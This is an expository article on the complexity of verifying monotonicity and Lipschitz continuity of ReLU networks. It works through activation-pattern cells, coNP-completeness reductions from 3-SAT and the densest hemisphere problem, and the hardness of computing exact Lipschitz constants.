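# The complexity of verifying monotonicity, Lipschitz continuity and other global properties of neural networks

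## What is a global property, and what does it mean for checking one to be hard?

A neural network computes a function from numerical inputs to numerical outputs. A global property is a claim about that function over its whole input domain. Two common examples are monotonicity, the claim that raising a particular input never lowers the output, and Lipschitz continuity, the claim that the output never changes more than L times as fast as the input. Regulators already require monotonicity in some areas. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) lists credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) describes a violation in which an admissions model picks student X over student Y, although Y has the higher score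 and the two are otherwise identical.

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove or refute such claims mathematically for a given network. Most work has addressed local properties, which concern only the inputs near one known data point. The most common is local robustness, which requires every input within distance ε of an input c to receive the same class as c. Boetius and Leue (2023) object in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that such checks cover the input space only sparsely, so inputs far from the known data have no guarantee.

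Spot checks can also miss violations. Liu and colleagues trained a network on COMPAS, a dataset of recidivism risk scores, where the score should be monotone in 4 of the 13 features. When they varied each of the four separately from one data point, the network's output looked monotone every time. But they found a second point that got a higher score than the first, even though it was no higher on any of the four features and identical on the other nine. Ruling out such cases requires accounting for all combinations of feature values.

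### ReLU networks and their cells

A ReLU network passes its input through one or more hidden layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant (the bias), and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise, which is written ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The network's output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values. Papers count depth differently, so it is clearer to give the number of hidden layers. For example, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) counts the output layer too, so its "2-layer network" has one hidden layer.

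A neuron is active at an input if its weighted sum plus bias is positive there. The activation pattern at an input is the list of which neurons are active. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that the inputs sharing one pattern always form a convex region. On such a region, each neuron either always passes its sum on unchanged or always outputs 0, so the network computes a single linear formula, w·x + b. When the region is full-dimensional (in the plane, an area rather than a line or a point), it is called a cell, and w is the gradient on that cell. The i-th component of w is the rate at which the output changes as input i rises. Once the pattern is known, w is easy to compute by setting the weights of the inactive neurons to zero and multiplying the weight matrices together.

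A small network makes this concrete. It has two inputs, one hidden layer of three neurons, and no biases:

f(x) = ReLU(3x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂)

Each neuron switches on or off along a line through the origin, and the three lines cut the plane into six wedges, which are the cells. The table lists them anticlockwise. The gradient in each cell is the sum of the weight vectors of the active neurons, so in the first row it is (3, 1) + (1, −3) = (4, −2).

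| A point in the cell | Active neurons | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | first and third | (4, −2) |
| (5, 2) | first | (3, 1) |
| (1, 1) | first and second | (2, 3) |
| (−1, 0) | second | (−1, 2) |
| (−5, −2) | second and third | (0, −1) |
| (0, −1) | third | (1, −3) |

Three neurons allow 2³ = 8 patterns, but two of them have no cell. The three neurons are never all active, because if the second and third are active, then 3x₂ < x₁ < 2x₂, which forces x₂ and then x₁ to be negative, so the first is inactive. All three are inactive only at the origin, which is a single point and therefore not a cell.

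Larger networks have far more cells. With m neurons in one hidden layer and d inputs, the maximum is the sum of the binomial coefficients "m choose i" for i from 0 to d. For three neurons and two inputs, the maximum is seven (the example has six because its lines all meet at the origin). Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, trained a network with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons and counted 91 cells in the square from −1 to 1. For a network with 13 inputs, as in the COMPAS data, and 100 hidden neurons, the maximum is about 8 × 10¹⁵.

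### Monotonicity and the Lipschitz constant

Let f be a single-output network whose domain is a box, meaning that each input ranges over an interval. Then f is monotone in input i if f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x and x′ are points of the domain that agree in all other coordinates and xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ. Liu and colleagues define monotonicity for a group of inputs at once. On a box, this is equivalent to monotonicity in each input of the group, since one can raise the inputs one at a time without leaving the box.

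The Lipschitz constant needs a way of measuring distance. For p ≥ 1 the p-norm of a vector v is ‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + … + |v_d|ᵖ)^(1/p), and the ∞-norm is the largest |vᵢ|. The Lipschitz constant of f in the p-norm is the smallest L that satisfies

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ₚ for all x and y in the domain.

Every ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant, so the interesting matter is how large it is.

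Both definitions compare two inputs. Claims that relate several runs of the same system are called hyperproperties, and *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) applies the notion to neural networks. In the example, the output is 2 at (−2, 0) and 1 at (−1, 0). Neither value is wrong by itself, but together they show that raising x₁ can lower f. Local robustness is simpler because the class of the reference point c is known beforehand, so one input near c with a different class is enough to disprove robustness there. Requiring local robustness at every point does not give a sensible global property. Boetius and Leue observe that if every input had to share its class with all its near neighbours, the network would have to give every input the same class.

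Most verifiers, however, handle claims about one input at a time. The standard way round this is the two-copy encoding, also known as self-composition. Run f twice side by side, once on x and once on x with t added to the i-th coordinate, and subtract:

D(x, t) = f(x + t·eᵢ) − f(x),

where eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. D is again a ReLU network, with twice as many neurons and one more input. And f is monotone in input i exactly when D(x, t) ≥ 0 for all t ≥ 0 that keep both points in the domain. That is a claim about single inputs of D. In the example D has six hidden neurons, and D at x = (−2, 0), t = 1 equals −1.

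The same construction works for a proposed Lipschitz bound L. The two copies take x and y as inputs, and the bound holds if L·‖x − y‖ₚ − |f(x) − f(y)| is never negative. A ReLU network can compute this whole expression when p is 1 or ∞, because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a) and ReLUs can also compute a maximum.

An error in the link between the copies can change which property is checked. Boetius and Leue's formula for monotonicity orders the i-th coordinates of the two inputs but leaves the other coordinates free. Only a network that ignores every input except the i-th could satisfy the formula as printed. Wurm requires the other coordinates to be equal, which gives the usual meaning.

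### The same claims in one copy

For ReLU networks, monotonicity can also be checked through the gradients. On a convex domain with an interior, such as a box, the network is monotone in input i exactly when the i-th component of the gradient is non-negative on every cell.

One direction is immediate. If the gradient on some cell has a negative i-th component, then raising xᵢ slightly from a point inside that cell keeps the point in the cell and lowers the output.

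For the other direction, we take two points that differ only in coordinate i. Because the domain is convex, it contains the segment between them. Usually the segment crosses finitely many cells, and the output along it traces a continuous broken line. Every piece slopes upward or is flat, so the line cannot end lower than it began. If the segment runs along the border between two cells, no single gradient applies there, but we can shift the segment slightly, towards the inside of the domain if necessary, so that it passes through the interiors of cells. The inequality holds for the shifted segment and, because f is continuous, also holds in the limit as the shift shrinks to zero.

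Convexity matters here because if the domain had a gap, the output could rise on both sides of the gap and still drop across it.

The first components of the gradients in the table are 4, 3, 2, −1, 0 and 1. Because −1 is negative, f is not monotone in x₁. The second components include −2, −1 and −3, so f is not monotone in x₂ either. Adding x₁ to f raises every first component by 1. The smallest is then 0, so f + x₁ is monotone in x₁.

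A local check can easily miss the failure. At (1, 1) the gradient is (2, 3), and no neuron switches within a Euclidean distance of 0.44, so checking only that region would show f increasing in both inputs.

On a convex domain, the Lipschitz constant can also be expressed in terms of gradients, as the largest dual norm of any cell's gradient. The dual of the p-norm is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the 1-norm and ∞-norm are duals of each other and the 2-norm is its own dual. In the example, the cell with gradient (4, −2) has the largest dual norm for all three of the usual norms, giving a Lipschitz constant of 4 for p = 1, √20 ≈ 4.47 for p = 2, and 6 for p = ∞.

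These checks should count only full-dimensional cells, because software can return false gradients at the borders. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, write the identity function as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which has slope 1 everywhere. But PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0, so it returns a slope of 2 at x = 0. The same convention can spoil a monotonicity check, because it gives a slope of −1 at 0 for −x + 2ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(−x), which is also the identity. Ignoring the borders loses nothing, and *LipBaB* (2021) makes the same point for exact Lipschitz computation, which need not account for points where the network has no derivative.

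A network can also have more cells than its function has linear pieces. For example, one can build f + x₁ from ReLUs by writing x₁ as ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁). The two extra neurons switch along the line x₁ = 0, which splits two of the six cells to make eight, but the gradient is the same on both sides of that line. Hanin and Rolnick warn that the literature often conflates the regions where the pattern is constant with the regions where the function is linear. The difference is harmless for checking monotonicity, since the extra cells only repeat a gradient.

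### What "hard" means

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with the length of the input, which here is the written description of the network. P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, for instance in time proportional to the square or cube of the length. NP is the class in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives the example of Sudoku, where a finished grid is easy to check even if it took a long time to find. coNP is the class in which every "no" answer has such a proof.

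The question "Is this network monotone in input i?" belongs to coNP, because the activation pattern of a bad cell serves as a short proof that the answer is no. The checker computes the gradient for that pattern, checks that the i-th component is negative, and confirms that some cell has that pattern. This last step is a linear program (a system of linear inequalities), which can be solved in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use patterns as proofs in this way for a related problem, whether some allowed input leads to an output in a given set. An earlier argument used the input itself as the proof, without showing that it could be written down in few enough digits. A "yes" answer to the monotonicity question is a claim about every cell, and no known proof format for it is always short.

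The standard yardstick for hardness is 3-SAT. An instance is a list of clauses over true-or-false variables, each clause joining three variables or negated variables by "or", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange use this example:

(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃)

Setting X₁ and X₂ to true satisfies it. With four variables, one could try all 16 assignments, but with 100 variables there are more than 10³⁰.

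A reduction is a polynomial-time translation from one problem to another that preserves the answer. If 3-SAT reduces to a question about networks, then a fast algorithm for that question would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The translation is possible because neurons can compute logical operations. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 0 when all three are 0 and 1 otherwise, just as a clause is false only when all three of its literals are false. But a network's inputs can also be values such as 0.4, which represent neither true nor false. Sälzer and Lange found published proofs that mishandled such values, and repaired one of them.

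A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP; 3-SAT is NP-complete. coNP-completeness is defined the same way for coNP. The distinction between NP-complete and coNP-complete matters little for running time, because any algorithm that decides a question also decides its negation. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) negates "does some input do this?" to get "do all inputs avoid it?", and notes that the verifiers Marabou and α,β-CROWN certify the second form. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025), and later Wurm, prove that checking monotonicity of ReLU networks is coNP-complete.

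All such results are conditional on P and NP being different, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of these complete problems would make P and NP equal. Almost nobody expects them to be equal, but nobody has disproved it. The machine-written proof in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* concerns a related algebraic question and does not settle whether P equals NP.

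P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial-time algorithms. To show how slow an algorithm must be, researchers often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^o(n), where the exponent grows more slowly than n. ETH is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, and it may be in some doubt. In *Another AI Breakthrough*, Twyman relays a report that an AI system has found a 3-SAT algorithm fast enough to refute ETH, and that the two computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis are among those leading the review. The source is a personal blog that repeats a chatbot's summary, so it is weak evidence. If the claim holds up, lower bounds on running time that assume ETH would lose their support, but results that assume only P ≠ NP would not be affected.

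### Sound and complete verifiers

Two words describe what a verifier guarantees. A sound verifier never reports that a property holds when it fails. A complete verifier, given enough time, always decides whether the property holds. (Boetius and Leue put a little more into "sound": for them the verifier must report that a property holds if and only if it does.)

The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is 0 up to x = 0, climbs to 1 at x = 1, and stays there, so it is monotone. A crude verifier might treat the two neurons as independent. It would then include the case where the second is active and the first is not, which gives a slope of −1, and would have to return "unknown". That verifier is sound, since its lower bound on the slope is always valid, but it is incomplete. A complete verifier would also check whether that case can occur. The case requires x > 1 and x ≤ 0, which no x satisfies, so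 the verifier would confirm that the function is monotone.

Unless P = NP, no verifier for a coNP-complete property can be sound and complete and also run in polynomial time on every network. Designers may accept long running times on some networks, let the verifier return "don't know" on some, or restrict the kind of network it takes.

### What a worst-case result implies about one network

A hardness theorem implies little about any single network. There may be a short proof that the network is monotone, or that it is not. The theorem concerns algorithms that must handle every network, including those built from 3-SAT formulas. Wurm makes the same point about a problem in an even harder class, noting that a complete problem may still have easy instances.

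Some instances are provably easy. Sälzer and Lange point out that their problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit. With k neurons there are at most 2ᵏ patterns, and each requires solving one linear program. For k = 10 that is about a thousand small computations, but for k = 1,000 this method is infeasible.

Evidence also suggests that ordinary networks have far fewer activation patterns than the maximum, which grows exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick prove that randomly initialised networks have, on average, at most (T·N)^d / d! regions per unit of volume, where N is the number of neurons, d is the number of inputs (with N at least d) and T is a constant. Depth does not appear in the bound. In their experiments, the number of regions changed little during training. Because d is an exponent in the bound, these results are encouraging for networks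 with two or three inputs but much less so for networks with hundreds.

Experience with solvers supports this. Jordan and Dimakis computed exact Lipschitz constants by mixed-integer programming, a general optimisation method that takes exponential time in the worst case. They say such solvers are typically far faster, but they thought their own method unlikely to scale to very large image classifiers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts the practical limit for verification tools at a few million neurons, though that figure covers the field in general, where most properties are local.

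*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) analyses networks with independent random noise added to every weight and bias before verification. It proves that no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP efficiently, which most researchers doubt. So the hard cases are not isolated networks whose difficulty depends on finely tuned weights. However, the theorem allows an adversary to choose the starting network, and it does not estimate how often ordinary training ends up near a hard one.

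## How hard is it to check whether a network is monotone?

Wurm proves that checking monotonicity is coNP-complete for networks whose allowed inputs form a polyhedron, which is a region defined by linear inequalities, such as a box. Wurm shows that every violation has a short proof, and turns any 3-SAT formula into a network that is monotone exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

### Why every violation has a short proof

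A violation is a pair of allowed inputs x and x′ that agree in every coordinate except the i-th, with xᵢ < x′ᵢ and f(x) > f(x′). A proof that a violation exists consists of two activation patterns, one for each copy of the network, with one bit per neuron in each pattern. It does not need to include x and x′ themselves.

Given the two patterns, every neuron's value becomes a linear formula in x or x′. The checker then sets up a linear program whose unknowns are x and x′. The constraints are that

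- x and x′ are allowed inputs,
- x′ⱼ = xⱼ for every j other than i, and x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ,
- each neuron's weighted sum plus bias is at least 0 if the pattern lists it as active, and at most 0 if not.

The program maximises f(x) − f(x′). A violation with these activation patterns exists exactly when the maximum is positive or unbounded. The program needs no strict inequalities, which linear programs cannot handle, because a neuron whose sum is exactly 0 outputs 0 whether it is counted as active or inactive.

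In the three-neuron example from the previous section, f is 2 at (−2, 0) and 1 at (−1, 0), and only the second neuron is active at both points. For two points x and x′ with this activation pattern and x₂ = x′₂, f(x) − f(x′) = (−x₁ + 2x₂) − (−x′₁ + 2x′₂) = x′₁ − x₁, which is positive when x₁ < x′₁. So a pair of three-bit patterns, one for each point, is enough to prove that f is not monotone in x₁.

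The single-pattern proof, which relies on a negative gradient component, is even shorter, but it requires a domain with an interior. Suppose the allowed inputs satisfy x₁ + x₂ = 1. No two of them differ in x₁ alone, so every network is monotone in x₁ on this domain, whatever its gradients. The two-pattern proof remains valid on such domains.

Wurm derives membership from a more general lemma, which relies on Sontag's 1985 theorem about the language of real addition. Sentences in this language quantify over real numbers and combine linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", but never multiply two variables. Sontag's theorem relates the difficulty of deciding such a sentence to how often its quantifiers switch between "for all" and "there exists". Deciding sentences with only "there exists" is NP-complete, and deciding sentences with only "for all" is coNP-complete. Each switch moves the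 problem up one level in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes with NP and coNP at the first level.

A ReLU network fits into this language because y = ReLU(z) is equivalent to

(y = z and z ≥ 0) or (y = 0 and z ≤ 0).

Joining one such formula per neuron with "and" gives a description of the whole network whose length is proportional to the network's size. Monotonicity then becomes a sentence of the form "for all x and x′, and for all neuron values that the network produces on them, if x and x′ are allowed and x′ differs from x only by an increase in coordinate i, then the output at x is at most the output at x′". The neuron values can be covered by "for all" because the inputs determine them. The sentence therefore contains only "for all", so the problem is in coNP.

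The lemma also shows that checking monotonicity, which compares two inputs, is in no harder a complexity class than checking a claim about single inputs, such as "every allowed input gives an output between 0 and 1". Both claims need only one block of "for all". The lemma requires the weights to be known constants. If they were unknowns too, the formula would multiply weights by neuron values, and Sontag's theorem would no longer apply.

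### From a 3-SAT formula to a network

To prove hardness, Wurm builds a network from a formula with n variables and m clauses. Each variable u gets one input z, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The rest of the network consists of small groups of neurons, usually called gadgets.

| Gadget | Formula | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Literal u | 2·ReLU(z − ½) − 2·ReLU(z − 1) | 0 up to z = ½, then rises to 1 at z = 1 and stays there |
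| Literal not-u | 2·ReLU(½ − z) − 2·ReLU(−z) | 1 up to z = 0, then falls to 0 at z = ½ and stays there |
| Clause | ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), where s is the sum of its three literal values | s, capped at 1 |
| Indicator | g = ReLU(M − (m − 1)), where M is the sum of all clause values | positive only if M exceeds m − 1 |

When all inputs are 0 or 1, M is the number of satisfied clauses. Wurm handles fractional inputs by rounding each coordinate to 1 if it is above ½ and to 0 otherwise. If the rounded assignment makes a clause false, then all three of its literals are false, and the table shows that each of them already had the value 0 before rounding. That clause therefore adds nothing to M, and every other clause adds at most 1. So M is at most the number of clauses that the rounded assignment satisfies, and fractional inputs cannot raise its maximum.

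If the formula is unsatisfiable, M is at most m − 1 everywhere, so g is identically zero. If it is satisfiable, a satisfying assignment gives M = m and g = 1.

The last step turns "g is identically zero" into a question about monotonicity. Add one more input t, which ranges from 0 to 1, and let the network output

F(z, t) = ReLU(g(z) − t),

where z now stands for all n original inputs. If g is identically zero, then F = ReLU(−t) = 0 throughout the domain. A constant function is monotone. If instead g(z) = 1 for some z, then raising t from 0 to 1 at that z lowers F from 1 to 0. So F is monotone in t exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

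The formula "u" is satisfiable and "u and not-u" is unsatisfiable, so these two single-variable formulas illustrate both outcomes. A 3-SAT clause needs three literals, so "u" becomes (u or u or u), and "u and not-u" becomes (u or u or u) and (not-u or not-u or not-u).

| z | Literal u | Literal not-u | g for "u" | M for "u and not-u" | g for "u and not-u" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
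| 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For "u and not-u", one of the two literals is always 0, so M never exceeds 1, and g = ReLU(M − 1) stays at 0. The network F is constant and therefore monotone. For "u", g reaches 1, and at z = 1 the output is 1 − t, which falls as t rises.

Without the restriction to t ≥ 0, F would not be monotone even for an unsatisfiable formula, because ReLU(−t) falls as t rises when t is negative. Replacing t with ReLU(t) makes the result hold on the whole input space. Checking whether a network is monotone in every input is also coNP-complete, since F is constant, and so monotone in every input, when the formula is unsatisfiable, but is not monotone in t when the formula is satisfiable.

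The hard networks are fairly small. For t ≥ 0, the final neuron can compute ReLU(M − (m − 1) − t) without a separate neuron for g, so the network needs only three hidden layers. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses then gives a network of 1,203 neurons: 400 literal neurons, 800 clause neurons, two neurons to carry t through the first two layers, and the final neuron.

### The 2025 proof and the order it leaves open

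Wurm had already claimed coNP-completeness a year earlier, in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, and the 2026 paper acknowledges this. The earlier paper is about rules that algorithms extract from a network to explain it, including vague ones like "if x₁ is big and x₂ is small, then the output is big". Wurm makes these precise as monotonicity rules. In the simplest version, a rule has a matrix A and holds for a network N if

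Ax ≤ Ay implies N(x) ≤ N(y), for all x and y,

where Ax ≤ Ay means that the inequality holds in every row.

The matrix A determines which pairs of inputs the rule compares. For ordinary monotonicity in xᵢ, A needs one row that selects xᵢ and two rows for every other coordinate xⱼ, one for xⱼ and one for −xⱼ, which together force xⱼ to be equal in both inputs. The 2026 paper describes ordinary monotonicity as the case where A selects a single coordinate. Taken literally, that description would let the other coordinates change, which would give a much stronger property.

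The 2025 hardness proof for ReLU networks uses nearly the same gadgets. It shows that when the formula is unsatisfiable, the network always outputs zero and so satisfies every monotonicity rule. But a reduction also requires the converse, that the network violates the rule whenever the formula is satisfiable. The proof does not show this explicitly, and whether it holds depends on A, which the proof does not specify.

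If A is the zero matrix, the argument works unchanged. The condition on the inputs becomes 0 ≤ 0, which always holds, so the rule requires N(x) ≤ N(y) for all x and y. Only a constant network can satisfy this. The network built from a satisfiable formula outputs 1 at a satisfying assignment and 0 when every input is ½, so it breaks the rule. This makes the general problem coNP-hard. However, monotonicity doesn't normally mean that the output must be constant.

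If A is the identity matrix, the rule requires N to be monotone in every input, and the argument fails. For example, the formula "u" is satisfiable, but its network rises from 0 to 1 as z increases, so it is monotone. To fix this, the reduction can first test whether setting every variable to true satisfies the formula. If it does, the formula is satisfiable, and the reduction outputs a fixed network that is not monotone. Otherwise, it builds N as before, and N is 0 at (1, …, 1). Any satisfying assignment is at or below (1, …, 1) in every coordinate, and N is 1 there, so N is not monotone.

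That test is not enough for monotonicity in one chosen input. The formula "u and not-w" is satisfiable and passes the test, since setting both variables to true does not satisfy it, but its network is monotone in the input for u. Adding a new variable w and the clause "not-w" to any formula fixes this. The question is then whether the network is monotone in the input for w. If the original formula is unsatisfiable, so is the new one, and the network is constant and therefore monotone. If the original formula has a satisfying assignment, the output there is 1 with w = 0 and drops to 0 when w rises to 1. With this extra clause, the 2025 network gives a hardness proof for ordinary monotonicity, with no restriction on the domain.

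The 2025 paper also covers Boolean networks, which have inputs of 0 or 1, neurons that apply a step function, and weights and biases of −1, 0 or 1. Here Wurm does choose A, setting it to the identity matrix, and includes the test at (1, …, 1). The problem is coNP-complete for these networks too.

The 2026 construction improves on this mainly by being complete and by addressing the property people actually want to check, which is monotonicity in one named input with the others fixed. The 2025 proof for ReLU networks already used only ReLU neurons, so avoiding threshold activations is not new, though Wurm presents it as part of the advance. The 2026 argument also carries over to other activation functions, including sigmoids, which is a more substantial addition.

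### Is one hidden layer enough?

The networks in these proofs have at least three hidden layers. With no hidden layer, f is a linear function plus a constant, so checking monotonicity only requires checking the sign of one weight. The case of one hidden layer remains to be settled.

Checking claims about output values is already hard for networks with one hidden layer. Sälzer and Lange prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether such a network, with a single output, can reach a given value on the unit cube. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it is coNP-hard to decide whether the output always stays at or below a threshold, and this holds for any input set that contains an open set. Neither result settles monotonicity for one hidden layer, because turning a network g with threshold t into ReLU(g − t) adds a layer. Froese and colleagues classify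 several problems for shallow networks, including computing the Lipschitz constant, but not monotonicity.

No published theorem appears to cover this case, but hardness follows in a few lines from a much older result in geometry. We give the full argument because it has not been peer reviewed.

Johnson and Preparata (1978), in *The Densest Hemisphere Problem*, studied a question from political science. Each voter's preferences on d issues form a vector, and the aim is to find a position that as many voters as possible are likely to support. The yes-or-no version is to decide, given vectors v₁, …, vₙ and a target k, whether some x satisfies vⱼ·x > 0 for at least k of the vectors. Such an x is the axis of an open hemisphere that contains at least k of them. Johnson and Preparata prove that this problem is NP-complete when d is unrestricted.

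The link to neural networks is that a neuron ReLU(vⱼ·x) is active exactly when vⱼ·x > 0. So the question is whether some input activates at least k neurons. Pick a coordinate i in which every vector has a non-zero entry vⱼᵢ, and define

f(x) = (k − ½)·xᵢ − Σⱼ (1/vⱼᵢ)·ReLU(vⱼ·x).

When neuron j is active, its term contributes −(1/vⱼᵢ)·vⱼᵢ = −1 to the rate at which f changes with xᵢ. When it is inactive, it contributes nothing. On each cell, then, the i-th component of the gradient is

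k − ½ − (number of active neurons).

This is negative exactly when at least k neurons are active. If some x makes k of the products vⱼ·x positive, they stay positive at all points close enough to x, and some of those points lie inside a cell. So f fails to be monotone in xᵢ exactly when some open hemisphere contains at least k of the vectors. The linear term adds two neurons to the same hidden layer, since xᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(−xᵢ). The network has n + 2 hidden neurons and no biases.

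We can test this with i = 1 on the vectors from the earlier example, (3, 1), (−1, 2) and (1, −3), which give output weights −⅓, 1 and −1. At most two of these neurons are ever active together, so for k = 3 the smallest slope in x₁ is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 and f is monotone in x₁. This agrees with the fact that no open half-plane contains all three vectors. For k = 2 the smallest slope is −0.5, and f falls from −0.5 at (1, 0) to −1 at (2, 0).

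Two details of the geometric result need checking. The first is the requirement that each vector v have a non-zero entry vᵢ. An invertible change of coordinates can always arrange this if no vector is zero, but the hard instances already meet the requirement. Johnson and Preparata start from MAX 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment satisfies at least N of a list of two-literal clauses. Their vectors have one coordinate per variable, whose sign stands for true or false, plus a reference coordinate and some auxiliary ones. One group of vectors forces the reference coordinate of x to be positive. Another keeps each variable's coordinate well away from zero, so that every variable is either true or false. A third has one vector per clause, which falls inside the hemisphere only if the clause is true. The reference entry is 1 or −2 in all three groups, so taking that coordinate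 as i gives output weights of −1 and ½.

Johnson and Preparata write out the proof for closed hemispheres, which also count vectors with v·x = 0, and leave the open version to the reader. The same proof works for the open version, because the x they build from a satisfying assignment never gives a product of exactly 0. In the other direction, if an open hemisphere contains enough vectors, so does the closed hemisphere with the same x.

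### The same result directly from 3-SAT

If biases are allowed and the domain is a box, one can also get there from 3-SAT without the geometry. This provides an independent check, and it shows how the difficulty grows with the number of inputs. Let all inputs, z₁ to zₙ and t, range from 0 to 1. Each variable gets two neurons, and each clause gets one:

- ReLU(z − 0.9 + 0.1t), which can be active only if z > 0.8,
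- ReLU(0.1 − z + 0.1t), which can be active only if z < 0.2,
- ReLU(L − 0.8 + 0.1t), where L adds up z for each plain literal in the clause and 1 − z for each negated one, and which can be active only if L > 0.7.

Every neuron has output weight −10, and the network also has a linear term (n + m − ½)·t. Each active neuron contributes −1 to the slope in t, so the slope is n + m − ½ minus the number of active neurons. It is negative only if at least n + m neurons are active. The two neurons of a variable are never active together, so exactly one neuron for each variable and the neuron for every clause must be active. Every z is then either above 0.8, which we read as true, or below 0.2, which we read as false. If a clause had three false literals, its L would be below 0.6 and its neuron would be inactive. Every clause therefore has a true literal, and the assignment satisfies the formula.

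Conversely, all n + m of these neurons are active at a satisfying assignment and at nearby points inside the box, where the slope in t is −½. So the network is monotone in t exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

The network has only one more input than the formula has variables, so under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm can decide monotonicity of one-hidden-layer networks with d inputs in time 2^o(d) times a polynomial in the network's size. Liu and colleagues check networks of this shape by mixed-integer programming, but neither their method nor any other is likely to be fast on all of them. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that checking output values is already hard for deep networks with one input and four neurons per layer, so making networks narrow instead of shallow is unlikely to help much.

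## Why is the exact Lipschitz constant hard to compute?

The Lipschitz constant depends on the size of the full gradient in every cell, while monotonicity in input i depends only on the sign of one component. The gradient in a single cell is easy to compute, but a network can have an enormous number of cells, and any of them could have the largest gradient.

### Why the steepest cell decides

Recall that the Lipschitz constant is the largest dual norm of any cell's gradient. Froese and colleagues give an elementary proof in two halves.

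If a point x lies inside a cell with gradient a, then for a small enough step h, the point x + h is still in the cell, so the output changes by exactly a·h. The ratio |a·h| / ‖h‖ₚ depends only on the direction of h, and its maximum over all directions is the dual norm of a. So the Lipschitz constant is at least the dual norm of every cell's gradient.

For the other half, let M be the largest of these dual norms. As in the argument for monotonicity, the cells divide the segment between any two points x and y into pieces. Along each piece, the output changes by at most M times the piece's length. The pieces lie on one segment, so their lengths add up to ‖x − y‖ₚ, and the total change is at most M·‖x − y‖ₚ.

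In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(3x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂), the steepest cell has gradient (4, −2), and a different step from the origin attains the Lipschitz constant in each norm. The step to (2, −1) follows the gradient and raises f by 10 over a Euclidean distance of √5, a rate of √20 ≈ 4.47. In the 1-norm, the step to (1, 0) has length 1 and raises f by 4, and in the ∞-norm, the step to (1, −1) has length 1 and raises f by 6.

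Jordan and Dimakis prove a more general formula that also covers functions with several outputs. A matrix then replaces the gradient, and the most that this matrix can stretch a vector replaces the dual norm. They state the formula for any open domain, but it also needs the domain to be convex. For example, ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2) is 0 up to x = 1 and 1 from x = 2 onwards. If the domain consists of the intervals (0, 1) and (2, 3), the gradient is 0 throughout, but the Lipschitz constant is 1.

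The obvious way to evaluate the formula is to list every cell and keep the largest norm. Froese and colleagues do this one hidden layer at a time. Within a cell of the layers processed so far, each neuron of the next layer computes ReLU of a linear function of the input, so it switches along a flat boundary. These boundaries cut the cell into smaller ones, and the algorithm keeps those that are full-dimensional. The running time is roughly proportional to the maximum number of cells. For 13 inputs and 100 neurons in one hidden layer, that maximum is about 8 × 10¹⁵, so a computer handling a billion cells per second could need three months. With 200 neurons, the maximum is more than ten thousand times larger.

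As with monotonicity, the activation pattern of one cell can serve as a short proof, in this case that the constant is at least L. For p = 2, the checker can compare squares to avoid square roots. For some other values of p, comparing the norm with L exactly is less straightforward, and Froese and colleagues assume that an efficient method exists. Under that assumption, "Is the constant at least L?" is in NP.

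### The reduction from quadratic optimisation

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. They start from the problem of minimising a concave quadratic function over a hypercube. Flipping the sign turns this into maximising a convex one:

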